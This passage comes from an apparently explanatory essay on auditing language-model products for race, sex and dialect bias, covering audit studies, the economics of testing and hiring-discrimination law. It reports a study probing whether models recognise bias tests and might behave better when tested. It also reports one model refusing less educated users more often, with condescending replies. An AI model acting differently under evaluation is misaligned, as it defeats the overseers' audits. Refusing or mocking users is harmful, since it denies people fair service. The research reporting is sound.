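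A model that made every nurse a woman and every construction worker a man would have the worst score on neutrality and stereotype, but a skew of zero if the list had equal numbers of typically male and typically female jobs. A model that made everyone a man would have the worst score on neutrality and skew, but zero on stereotype. In the short test of seven models, Llama-2 13B was the least biased on neutrality, the large version of Google's Flan-PaLM on skew, and the medium version on stereotype.

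Three tasks and three scores gave nine chances for the short test and a realistic task to agree on the least biased model. Among the three sizes of Llama-2, they agreed three times, as often as random picks would. Among all seven models, they never agreed, but random picks would have agreed only once or twice, so this doesn't show that the short test is worse than guessing.

The full rankings also matched poorly, with an average correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The nine correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Lum and colleagues also chose winners in an odd way. For skew and stereotype, they counted the most negative score as the least biased, so a model that wrote only about women would have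 won on skew.

Results on one realistic task were not much better at predicting results on another. The average correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and user profiles, 0.06 between stories and English lessons, and 0.18 between profiles and lessons. A company that sells a story generator would have learned almost nothing about its own product from a careful test of language lessons, even though both tests measured gender stereotypes about the same occupations.

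Builders can't always run the short test, because it needs next-word probabilities that some providers don't share. Lum and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Mixtral out of this part of the study for that reason. A test that counts what a model writes works with any model a builder can buy.

### Opposite results for GPT-3.5

A test can match the product's general purpose and still give the wrong answer. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used the CVs and video interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application by changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race and sex. Eight language models wrote a summary of each candidate and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

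The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. GPT-3.5's bias was about average. But in the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white candidates, and favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Both studies were correspondence audits of hiring, yet a builder who had read only one would have expected the wrong direction of bias in the other's setting.

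Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. Gaebler and colleagues gave the model long applications for teaching jobs and asked for a summary before the score, while Gao and colleagues gave it short profiles for entry-level jobs and allowed only a "yes" or "no" answer. The two teams may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5. Nobody has varied these features one at a time for this model, so the cause is unknown.

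Small changes to the instructions probably don't explain the difference. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt, dropped the summary, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules, left out the interviews, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 showed the same general pattern each time. Its bias was therefore stable within one hiring task, but the pattern did not hold in a different one.

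The cut-off also mattered. Before changing any names, Gaebler and colleagues calculated impact ratios for the real applicants. If the district had advanced only candidates with a 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have passed more often than white ones. If it had also advanced those with a 4, white applicants would have passed more often. With a cut-off of 3, the rates would have been nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and the real applicants may have differed in qualifications. But two schools using the same scores with different cut-offs could have reported different impact ratios.

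*The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which funded the study, reports that the same pattern appeared across eleven models and that the differences were often only a few percentage points. It recommends a separate audit for each use.

### A test of hiring, lending and medical triage

Martin Lukk's FairFund-Bench, a 2026 study of charitable aid, suggested that question format could explain such disagreements. Models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

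The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of the three domains, they combined each of 12 nameless applications with 40 names that signalled race and sex. The models judged the applications in three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four candidates with ties allowed.

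Some of the ranking requests were obvious bias tests because they showed the same application under four names from different racial groups. In the disguised version, the four applications differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and list position. No single request looked like a bias test, but any racial preference would show up across many of them.

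Before collecting the data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and of women with men, in each domain and format. With that many comparisons, one or two would probably look statistically significant by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction. None remained significant after it.

The reversal that Lukk found did not appear in hiring. Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.092. They were 0.2 percentage points less likely to make the shortlist, with an interval from 0.5 points less likely to 0.2 points more likely. In the disguised rankings, they placed 0.03 positions higher, but the interval ran from 0.15 lower to 0.20 higher.

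Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the data can't show which is larger. Still, a product that always listed applicants alphabetically would give the same people this advantage every time, and a builder can prevent that by shuffling the list.

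### What the null results rule out

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that the models are fair or that the test was too weak. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore checked whether their data could rule out effects as large as those in the aid study, which were an advantage of 0.090 rating points and a penalty of 0.067 ranking positions. They could rule out a rating advantage that large in all three domains, but a smaller one remains plausible. In lending, the interval for Black applicants' ratings before the correction was 0.016 to 0.074 points, entirely above zero.

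The first hiring results for rankings were too imprecise, so the researchers added 3,000 more disguised lists. The combined data limit any penalty for Black applicants to 0.052 positions, or about one place lost in every 19 rankings. That is below the 0.067 positions they set out to exclude. However, the penalty in the aid study fell on Asian applicants, and the extra hiring analysis gives no such limit for them. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

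The researchers also planted known disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them.

| Planted disparity | Disparity found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected disparities of 0.25 or more. For disparities of 0.10 or less, it estimated the size roughly correctly but could not distinguish the disparity from zero. The effects in dispute are about that small.

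Most of the estimates are averages over five models, so they are weaker evidence about any single model. Racial bias in hiring ratings varied very little between the models, with an estimated spread of 0.02 standard deviations, so a builder has little reason to prefer one of the five on that basis. But the ranking results for individual models were much less precise. For Qwen3.5, the interval for Black applicants ran from 0.25 standard deviations worse than white applicants to 0.32 better.

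Gao and colleagues tested the same Qwen model and found a significant advantage of 1.04 percentage points for Black names in yes-or-no decisions. The newer study reports an average over five models, so one of them could still have a gap like that. The rating advantage in hiring is also in the same direction as the results of Gaebler and colleagues. It is only about 0.04 standard deviations, but the models, applications and instructions differ between the two studies, so we can't tell from them whether models have become less biased.

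Some products fall outside the study. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, but a screener with a fixed shortlist has to break them. The researchers signalled race and sex only through names, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that responds to a customer's dialect or a tool that sees photographs. Four of the five models ran with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the rating advantage for Black applicants in two models fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but this was a small exploratory test.

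### Whether models recognise a bias test

A model that can tell it is being tested for bias might behave better in the test than in the product. The aid study gave some reason for concern, because it found disparities several times larger when the test was disguised. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for.

When the models chose a purpose from a set of options, they called every obvious test a test of fairness. But they also chose that answer for 74% of the disguised lists that contained no demographic comparison, evidently because the options suggested it. When they described the purpose in their own words, they identified 89% of the obvious tests as tests of fairness, but only 2% of the disguised ones and none of the requests with a single application.

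The models also ranked the candidates equally in every obvious test. They did the same when the four applications were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called 89% of those lists bias tests. A tie may be the correct answer for identical applications rather than an attempt to hide a preference, so such a test can't show whether the models would favour anyone when the applications differ.

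Tests that present one application at a time, such as those by Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues, seem less exposed to this problem. The evidence is indirect, since a model's later description of a request may not reflect what influenced its decision. A builder can reduce the risk by using realistic applications of varying quality and never putting near-identical ones side by side.

### What a defensible comparison needs

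The best starting point for a bias test is the product's own task. For a CV screener, that means using real job adverts and the instructions and cut-off that the product will use, then counting who is shortlisted. If the product combines an embedder with a language model, the builder should compare complete combinations, because experiments by Kim and colleagues show that the best embedder for one language model can be the wrong one for another.

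Builders should test every format customers can use. A model that treats applicants equally when it rates them may not when it has to pick five to interview. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear change when models returned decisions through a software function instead of as text, but the interval for hiring decisions ran from −1.2 to 4.2 percentage points. That is too wide for a builder to assume the two formats are equivalent.

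Planting a disparity in the data is an inexpensive way to find out what a test would miss. A builder could copy the results, change a known share of one group's acceptances to rejections, and run the analysis again. An analysis that misses a planted gap of two percentage points can't rule out a real gap of that size. This checks only the statistics. Gaebler and colleagues also asked their models to state each candidate's race and sex, and the answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Without that check, a builder could mistake a model that failed to infer race or sex for one that inferred them but didn't use them.

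The groups also need equally good applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether rewording the instructions mattered, one new wording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points compared with white applicants', but a flaw in their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. Once they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

Every result needs an uncertainty interval, and small tests have wide ones. In Gao and colleagues' audit of 24,024 candidate pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs, advanced only the Black-named candidate in 443, and treated both alike in the rest. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Its standard error is about √(953 + 443) / 24,024, or 0.16 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.4 points.

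If the model behaved the same way but the builder tested only 1,000 pairs, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 3.6 points. The builder could tell that the model favoured white names, but not whether it was worse than a model with a gap of one point. The margin of error for the difference between two such models would be about 2.1 points either way. The more models a builder compares, the more likely the winner was partly lucky, so it makes sense to retest the best two or three on new applications.

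The builder should repeat the comparison for each new model and when the format of the decision changes. Routine additions to a document collection may not need a full retest. Kim and colleagues found that the best embedder for a balanced collection stayed the best after small shifts in the proportions of documents about men and women.

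## When poor service to some customers costs the seller money

A company can earn back the cost of a careful bias test if the test helps it keep customers who would otherwise leave because the product serves them badly. Whether it earns back enough depends largely on how many such customers it has.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a builder sells a chatbot by subscription, and the chatbot works less well for one group of customers. Some of them cancel who would have stayed if it had worked properly. The yearly value of keeping them is:

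gain = customers × group's share × yearly margin × avoidable loss

The margin is what the builder earns from each customer after costs. The avoidable loss is the fraction of the group that leaves each year because of the problem but would stay if the builder fixed it. Testing pays when the gain exceeds the combined cost of the test and the repair.

In an invented example, a builder has 100,000 customers with a margin of $50 each, and 8% of them belong to the poorly served group. The problem drives away 3% of that group each year, or 240 people, and keeping them would be worth $12,000. A $40,000 test would lose money even if the repair were free. With a million customers, fixing the same problem would be worth $120,000 a year, enough to pay for the test and leave $80,000 for the repair. The test alone would break even at about 333,000 customers.

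These figures count only one year. If each of the 240 customers stayed for three years, they would bring in $36,000, still less than the cost of the test. If the repair worked for a second year and kept another 240 customers, the test would pay for itself. But builders often change models, and a new model can bring the problem back or replace it with a different one.

The builder also has to decide whether to pay for a test before it knows if there is a problem. If only one test in four finds something worth fixing, the expected gain for the builder with a million customers falls from $120,000 to $30,000, and the $40,000 test no longer looks worthwhile.

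### Why small groups go untested

The gain from testing for bias against a group grows with the group's size, but the cost of the test hardly changes. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong for most customers and 13% wrong for one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the builder must grade about 1,800 answers from that group and 1,800 from other customers, whether the group makes up 1% of customers or 40%. In the invented example, a builder with a million customers would lose money by testing for any group smaller than about 2.7% of them. With 100,000 customers, the threshold would be 27%, so testing for most minorities would lose money.

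Radio has a similar problem, because a station costs about as much to run for a small audience as for a large one. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, found that the market served people better when more of their neighbours shared their tastes. Places with more Black residents had more stations aimed at Black listeners, and more of those residents listened to the radio. A larger white population did not help Black listeners and may have left them slightly worse off.

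Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, estimated the weight the radio market in effect gave each group's welfare. White listeners counted two to three times as much as Black listeners, and non-Hispanic listeners 1.5 to 2 times as much as Hispanic listeners. Berry and colleagues caution that greater variety for majorities does not by itself prove unequal treatment. Even a planner who valued everyone equally would provide more stations for larger groups, since each station would please more people.

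The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because Black listeners often wanted different stations, while a customer who gets poor answers wants the same product as everyone else. But in both cases somebody has to pay a fixed cost for something that benefits only one group. If a repair also helps other customers, they add to the seller's gain. For example, handling misspelled questions better would help native speakers who type carelessly as well as people learning the language.

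A larger market can make small groups worth serving. Waldfogel expected that satellite and internet technologies might help people whose tastes differed from their neighbours'. A reply on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out that the problem should not arise where fixed costs are low, citing the millions of websites for specialised audiences. A chatbot sold worldwide can have 100,000 customers in a group that makes up 1% of its customers. A builder of software for local clinics can't reach that scale but might be able to test more cheaply. If a language model did most of the grading and the test cost $4,000 instead of $40,000, the builder with 100,000 customers would have $8,000 left for the repair.

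### Which customers get worse answers

There is good evidence that language models serve some users worse than others. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models perform worse for speakers of non-standard dialects in tasks including translation, question answering and conversation. It attributes such gaps partly to training data that over-represents native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

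Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models answer the same question differently depending on who asks. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of the user. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography. The effect was smaller on 1,000 school science questions, where GPT-4's slight decline for less educated users was not statistically significant.

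The models differed more in how often they refused to answer. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than usual. The researchers judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, and some imitated broken English. A builder with many such customers would have had good reason to compare the three models.

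Real users rarely introduce themselves with a biography, though, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the invented biographies they used may have exaggerated the effect. The experiment is more relevant to chatbots that store what users have said about themselves.

OpenAI found much smaller differences when it changed only the user's name. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, took real messages to ChatGPT and generated new answers as if the sender had a different name. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the person using the chatbot, as opposed to someone the system judges. Across six OpenAI models, they found no significant differences in the accuracy or clarity of answers by gender or race.

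OpenAI also looked for pairs of answers that reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. For gender, the rate was below 0.1% over all English messages, but above 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. A language model rated the answers, and its judgements matched people's closely for gender but less so for race, so the racial results are less certain. OpenAI has continued this kind of testing. Its *GPT-5.5* system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, includes a section on first-person fairness.

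The two studies are compatible. The test changes only the name, so it can't detect worse answers to people who write differently, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. A builder's product could pass it and still serve people with limited English badly.

A newer experiment tested differences in writing directly. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model translate each into several English versions of varying quality. They scored the versions from 1 to 4 on features such as content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), then gave 5,000 of them to 34 models that anyone can download.

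The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they still gave worse answers to weaker requests. Each extra point on a feature of the request was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, on a five-point scale. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effect is linear, moving from the lowest to the highest level on the most influential feature would add 0.42 points (3 × 0.14), twice the gain from the larger model.

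Some of that gap may reflect missing information. The language model that graded the answers was also given a full translation of the original request, so it could have marked an answer down for omitting details that the weaker version never mentioned. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better answers, but better grammar and sentence construction went with slightly worse ones. A language model wrote the flawed English, which may differ from what learners write.

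Customers who don't use English can also get worse service. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check that the grader wasn't just biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher.

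None of these studies measured how many customers leave, which is the figure a builder most needs for the calculation. The avoidable loss could be small even where the quality gap is large, because customers seldom see the better answers others receive and have little reason to switch if every rival has the same weakness. But the calculation leaves out the new customers from the group that a builder could attract by fixing the problem before its rivals.

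### How product teams choose whom to test for

Interviews suggest that product teams make a rough version of this calculation. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) describes work with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams' products included chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. In workshops, seven of the teams planned tests to measure performance separately for each demographic group, and had to decide which groups to prioritize.

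Participants considered the severity of the harm, but also the size of the affected group and its importance to the business. One asked how to balance a severe problem for a small group against a milder problem for a large one. Another said that if an organisation talks only about business performance, the most commercially important groups will come first. Some teams also favoured problems that were easy to fix. One had quickly improved its product for speakers of British English, although Madaio and colleagues doubt that this group was especially badly served.

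Almost every team said its company ranked markets by commercial importance and launched products in that order. A manager of a text-prediction product said that language features often launched first in English in the United States and Canada. The manager worried that speakers of a low-priority language might get a productivity feature two years late and fall further behind. Until the company offered these speakers the product, there was no service to test.

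Testing was also hard to pay for. A manager of a text-summarisation product said the team had no budget for extra tests that needed new data. Several teams lacked demographic data on their users, partly because of their companies' privacy rules, and considered asking employees to volunteer their own. That would be cheaper, but employees may not write or speak like the customers who have the most trouble.

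The fraud-detection team sold software to money-transfer companies, and the software could wrongly flag a transfer as fraudulent. Government auditors wanted strict detection, while the companies didn't want to flag almost every client. The team sided with the companies, and its technical manager explained that "the customer defines what is the best metric". That choice probably spared some innocent people, because the people being flagged were the companies' paying clients. But nobody consulted those clients, and one group can still get far more than its share of false alarms even when the total falls.

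Most participants worked on language products, and the interviews predate ChatGPT. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so the participants may have cared more about bias than their colleagues did. A newer study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), drew on interviews with 26 software practitioners in several countries and found that fairness often had lower priority than missing features, delivery deadlines and the model's effectiveness.

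### When the person harmed is not the customer

Sellers have a much weaker revenue incentive to audit for allocation bias. Rejected job applicants aren't the seller's customers, so they add nothing to the revenue it could gain from an audit, however many of them the product harms.

An employer may lose money when a biased screener rejects good applicants, but the loss can be small. Suppose the screener drops the best of 50 applicants and the employer hires the second best. The employer loses only the difference between how well the two would have performed, while the rejected applicant loses the job.

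In 1957 the economist Gary Becker argued that such losses make discrimination expensive. According to *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (Essential Scholars, 2023), his main point was that employers who hire by race instead of productivity give up profit, though some will accept the loss to satisfy a "taste for discrimination". The economics blog Anti-Dismal, in *Are firms that discriminate more likely* (2016), gives an example in which one group of workers costs $15 an hour and an equally productive group costs $11.25. A firm with 100 workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, could save $750,000 a year by hiring the lower-paid group. It could then undercut its prejudiced rivals and drive them out of business.

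Becker's mechanism doesn't require anyone to measure bias. A firm with a fairer screening tool would hire better people and gain on its rivals even if it didn't know why. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) notes that, in Becker's theory, discriminating employers can survive indefinitely if they face little competition in selling their products.

For unfair rejections to cost an employer money, the disadvantaged workers must also be available for lower pay than equally productive workers. *Discrimination, Economic*, an encyclopedia article, points out that if something such as an equal-pay law keeps their wages from falling, an employer loses nothing by rejecting them. Many employers that use screening software are in a similar position, because they set the pay for a job before they see any applications. If plenty of equally good people apply, the employer can unfairly reject one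 group and still hire someone just as productive at the same wage.

Shared models weaken the argument further. According to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*, Becker predicted that Black workers would move to the employers that discriminated least, which would reduce the harm to them. That works only if some employers discriminate less than others. If many employers buy screeners built on the same biased model, they may all reject the same applicants, and none gains an advantage by hiring people the others missed.

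A business customer can profit from bias. ULearnGo's *Competitive Markets and Discrimination*, a textbook chapter, describes an unprejudiced manager whose customers or staff are prejudiced. Treating minority workers fairly could drive away those customers or damage morale. A restaurant chain in that position might make more money with a hiring screener that favoured the staff its diners preferred. An employer that expected to pay for maternity leave might save money by passing over young women. In both cases, fixing the bias would make the screener less profitable for the employer, so a builder motivated only by sales would have no reason to offer a fix. Either practice could still expose the employer to a lawsuit.

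### Who pays for a repair

Even when a repair is worth its cost, the builder and the model developer may each prefer the other to pay. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyses a similar problem mathematically. In the model, the two companies first agree how to split the revenue from a product. The developer then brings the technology to some level of performance, and the builder decides whether to improve it further. Better performance brings in more revenue, but each improvement costs more than the last.

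In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of performance. A company's cost is the square of the performance it adds, multiplied by a cost factor. If d is the developer's share of the revenue, each company does best by adding:

developer's contribution = d / (2 × developer's cost factor)

builder's contribution = (1 − d) / (2 × builder's cost factor)

If both cost factors are 1 and the developer takes 80% of the revenue, the developer adds 0.40 and the builder adds 0.10. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25. A company does more of the work when it keeps more of the revenue or can do the work at a lower cost.

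Even a developer that could dictate the terms might therefore leave the builder some revenue. If the builder's cost factor is half the developer's, the developer makes the most profit by taking two-thirds of the revenue. The remaining third encourages the builder to make improvements that would cost the developer more to make.

Laufer and colleagues study general performance and do not consider bias, but their reasoning also applies to a bias repair that raises revenue, for example by keeping customers from leaving. Suppose a repair costs $100,000 and brings in $120,000, of which the builder receives 80%, or $96,000, and the developer $24,000. Neither would pay for the whole repair, even though together they would gain $20,000. They could solve the problem if the developer contributed between $4,000 and $24,000, but they would first have to agree that the problem existed.

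A model's developer can also combine gains that are small for each builder. Suppose 50 builders, each with 100,000 customers, use the same model, and each loses $12,000 a year to the same problem. No builder would pay for a $40,000 test, but together they could recover $600,000 a year. If the developer received 20% of that, it would have $120,000, enough for one test and an $80,000 repair. Small groups in larger markets benefit from scale in the same way.

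Developers can also make repairs that many builders can't. On the tasks Eloundou and colleagues examined, gender bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers. But the developer may never see a builder's own instructions, so it makes more sense for the builder to rewrite instructions that make its chatbot condescending, and for the developer to pay for a repair that helps the model understand a dialect.

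The developer may have less reason to pay for the repair than this example suggests, because developers commonly charge builders for the amount of text a model processes, not a share of revenue. When a builder keeps a $50 customer, the developer earns only the fees for that customer's extra use. The rest goes to the builder, so the builder has more reason to pay for the repair.

Laufer and colleagues divide builders into contributors, who improve the technology before selling it; free-riders, who sell it as it is; and abstainers, who stay out of the market. A builder that can already sell the product at a profit will contribute only if its share of the extra revenue from a small improvement exceeds the cost of making it. If employers won't pay more for a fairer CV screener, that extra revenue is zero, and the builder profits most by selling the screener with the bias still in it.

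## Legal liability as a reason to test and a reason not to

Rejected job applicants aren't customers of the company that makes the hiring software, but they can sue it, which gives the company a financial reason to look for bias. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage testing, because the company may have to hand any evidence of bias it finds to the applicants' lawyers.

### Mobley v. Workday

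Congress wrote the main American job discrimination statutes with employers, employment agencies and unions in mind. A company that sells screening software to employers doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued one such company, Workday. He alleges that companies using its platform rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

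Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday was covered because the statutes define an employer to include its agents. They said employers had handed Workday a task they used to do themselves, deciding which applicants to screen out. Workday replied that it supplies software and its customers make the hiring decisions.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let an amended version go ahead that July. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as an agent if its software recommended some applicants and rejected others, as Mobley alleged, because that is a traditional hiring function. On that reasoning, the seller of a spreadsheet that a recruiter sorts by hand would probably not be liable. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, which left disparate impact as the main theory.

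In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which allows the lawyers to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join. According to court filings cited by Sellers, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's tools. At one dollar each, that would come to $1.1 billion, but only a fraction of the applications could belong to a valid claim. Applicants have to opt in, and the judge can still break up the group if their cases turn out to be too different.

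The June 2026 ruling concerned California law. Workday argued that the state's anti-discrimination rules do not protect people outside California who apply for jobs elsewhere. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this argument "odd" at a hearing because it would seem to expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries. She then ruled that Workday could be liable under California law because it allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its headquarters there, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also allowed a claim that the software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history, to proceed, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

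No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. When ruling on whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes the complaint's factual claims are true. Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools look only at qualifications.

The case already means that a builder can't safely assume only its customers will be sued. Under Lin's reasoning, tools that score or reject applicants carry the most risk, while a tool that only copies phone numbers from CVs carries little. Other judges don't have to follow her, although the California Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about agents under state law in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023). A claim against the developer of a general-purpose language model would be harder to make, since the model plays no part in hiring until a builder uses it for that purpose.

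### What applicants have to prove and what they can win

In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, an employer can justify its practice by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs with less discrimination.

A comparison of language models could reveal a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose a builder finds that two models choose equally capable candidates, but the impact ratio for women is 0.70 with one and 0.95 with the other. If the builder keeps the first model, its report documents an alternative that the applicants' lawyers would otherwise have to find themselves, probably by paying an expert to test models after filing suit. If it switches to the second, the report helps its defence. A builder therefore has a legal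 reason to compare models only if it is prepared to act on the result.

The amount at stake for each applicant can be small. Someone who lost a 2% chance of a job paying $50,000 lost $1,000 in expected first-year pay, and few people would sue over that alone. Under Title VII, applicants who prove disparate impact can get back pay and a court order to change the practice, but not distress or punitive damages. Those who prove intentional discrimination can also get those damages, up to a combined $300,000 per person from the largest employers. California's statute has no such cap, which is one reason the June ruling matters.

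Collective and class actions make small losses worth suing over, but someone first has to suspect that the software is biased. Claims Journal reports little litigation over AI hiring tools so far. Experts attribute this to the complexity of such cases and to applicants not knowing that an employer used AI.

A builder that finds bias also has to be careful how it fixes the problem. Title VII forbids adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. But the Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Choosing a less biased model before launch is therefore safer than changing the results after seeing who passed.

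### State rules and the federal retreat

California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, give companies one of the clearest legal reasons to test. The rules make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to the defence. A court can consider the quality, scope and age of the test, what it found, and what the company did about it. Good testing doesn't guarantee a win, and a test of last year's model may count for little. The rules also cover companies that screen applicants on an employer's behalf, and they require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, so deleting an unwelcome result is risky.

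Passing an audit may not be a strong defense either. Sellers describes Stanford University research that found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit on its overall figures while systematically screening out Black applicants. A lawyer could use such a finding to argue that a company's test was too narrow.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to bar employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring and other employment decisions. The amendment also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. It doesn't require a bias audit. But because a discriminatory effect is enough for liability, an employer can't defend itself by saying that it never tested the software for bias.

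Connecticut has also passed comprehensive AI legislation, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) says the broader state laws generally build on existing civil-rights and consumer-protection law.

Colorado has moved away from a duty to prevent bias. Its original AI act would have required companies that use AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), focuses mainly on notice (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The bill covers automated decision-making technology in "consequential decisions", including those about employment and education. Its main requirements are transparency, documentation and consumer rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed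 and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). They apply when a tool materially influences a decision.

The new act still leaves companies exposed to discrimination claims. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes a new section on the civil liability of developers and deployers (the act's term for companies that use the technology). That liability depends on the technology's intended use, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). A company that markets a product for screening CVs would find it hard to argue that it didn't foresee the product's use in hiring.

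Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's own requirements, and PPC Land reports penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a problem first, unless the violation was known or repeated. The attorney general's office published draft rules in August 2026, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26.

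The replacement act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but a lawsuit could delay it. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the original act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the original act compelled developers to discriminate in violation of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. On April 27 a federal court blocked enforcement. PPC Land reports that the order also covers laws amending the original act, which may include the replacement.

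The federal government has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give such cases a low priority, and the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on the EEOC's guidelines went further. Applicants can still bring their own cases under Title VII, as Mobley has. But the EEOC can demand a company's records during an investigation, while a rejected applicant usually has to file a plausible complaint before seeing any. Without the agency's help, fewer applicants will see those records.

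### The FTC's warning about hidden steering

A company that corrects bias to satisfy a state might face a federal complaint. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a policy on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

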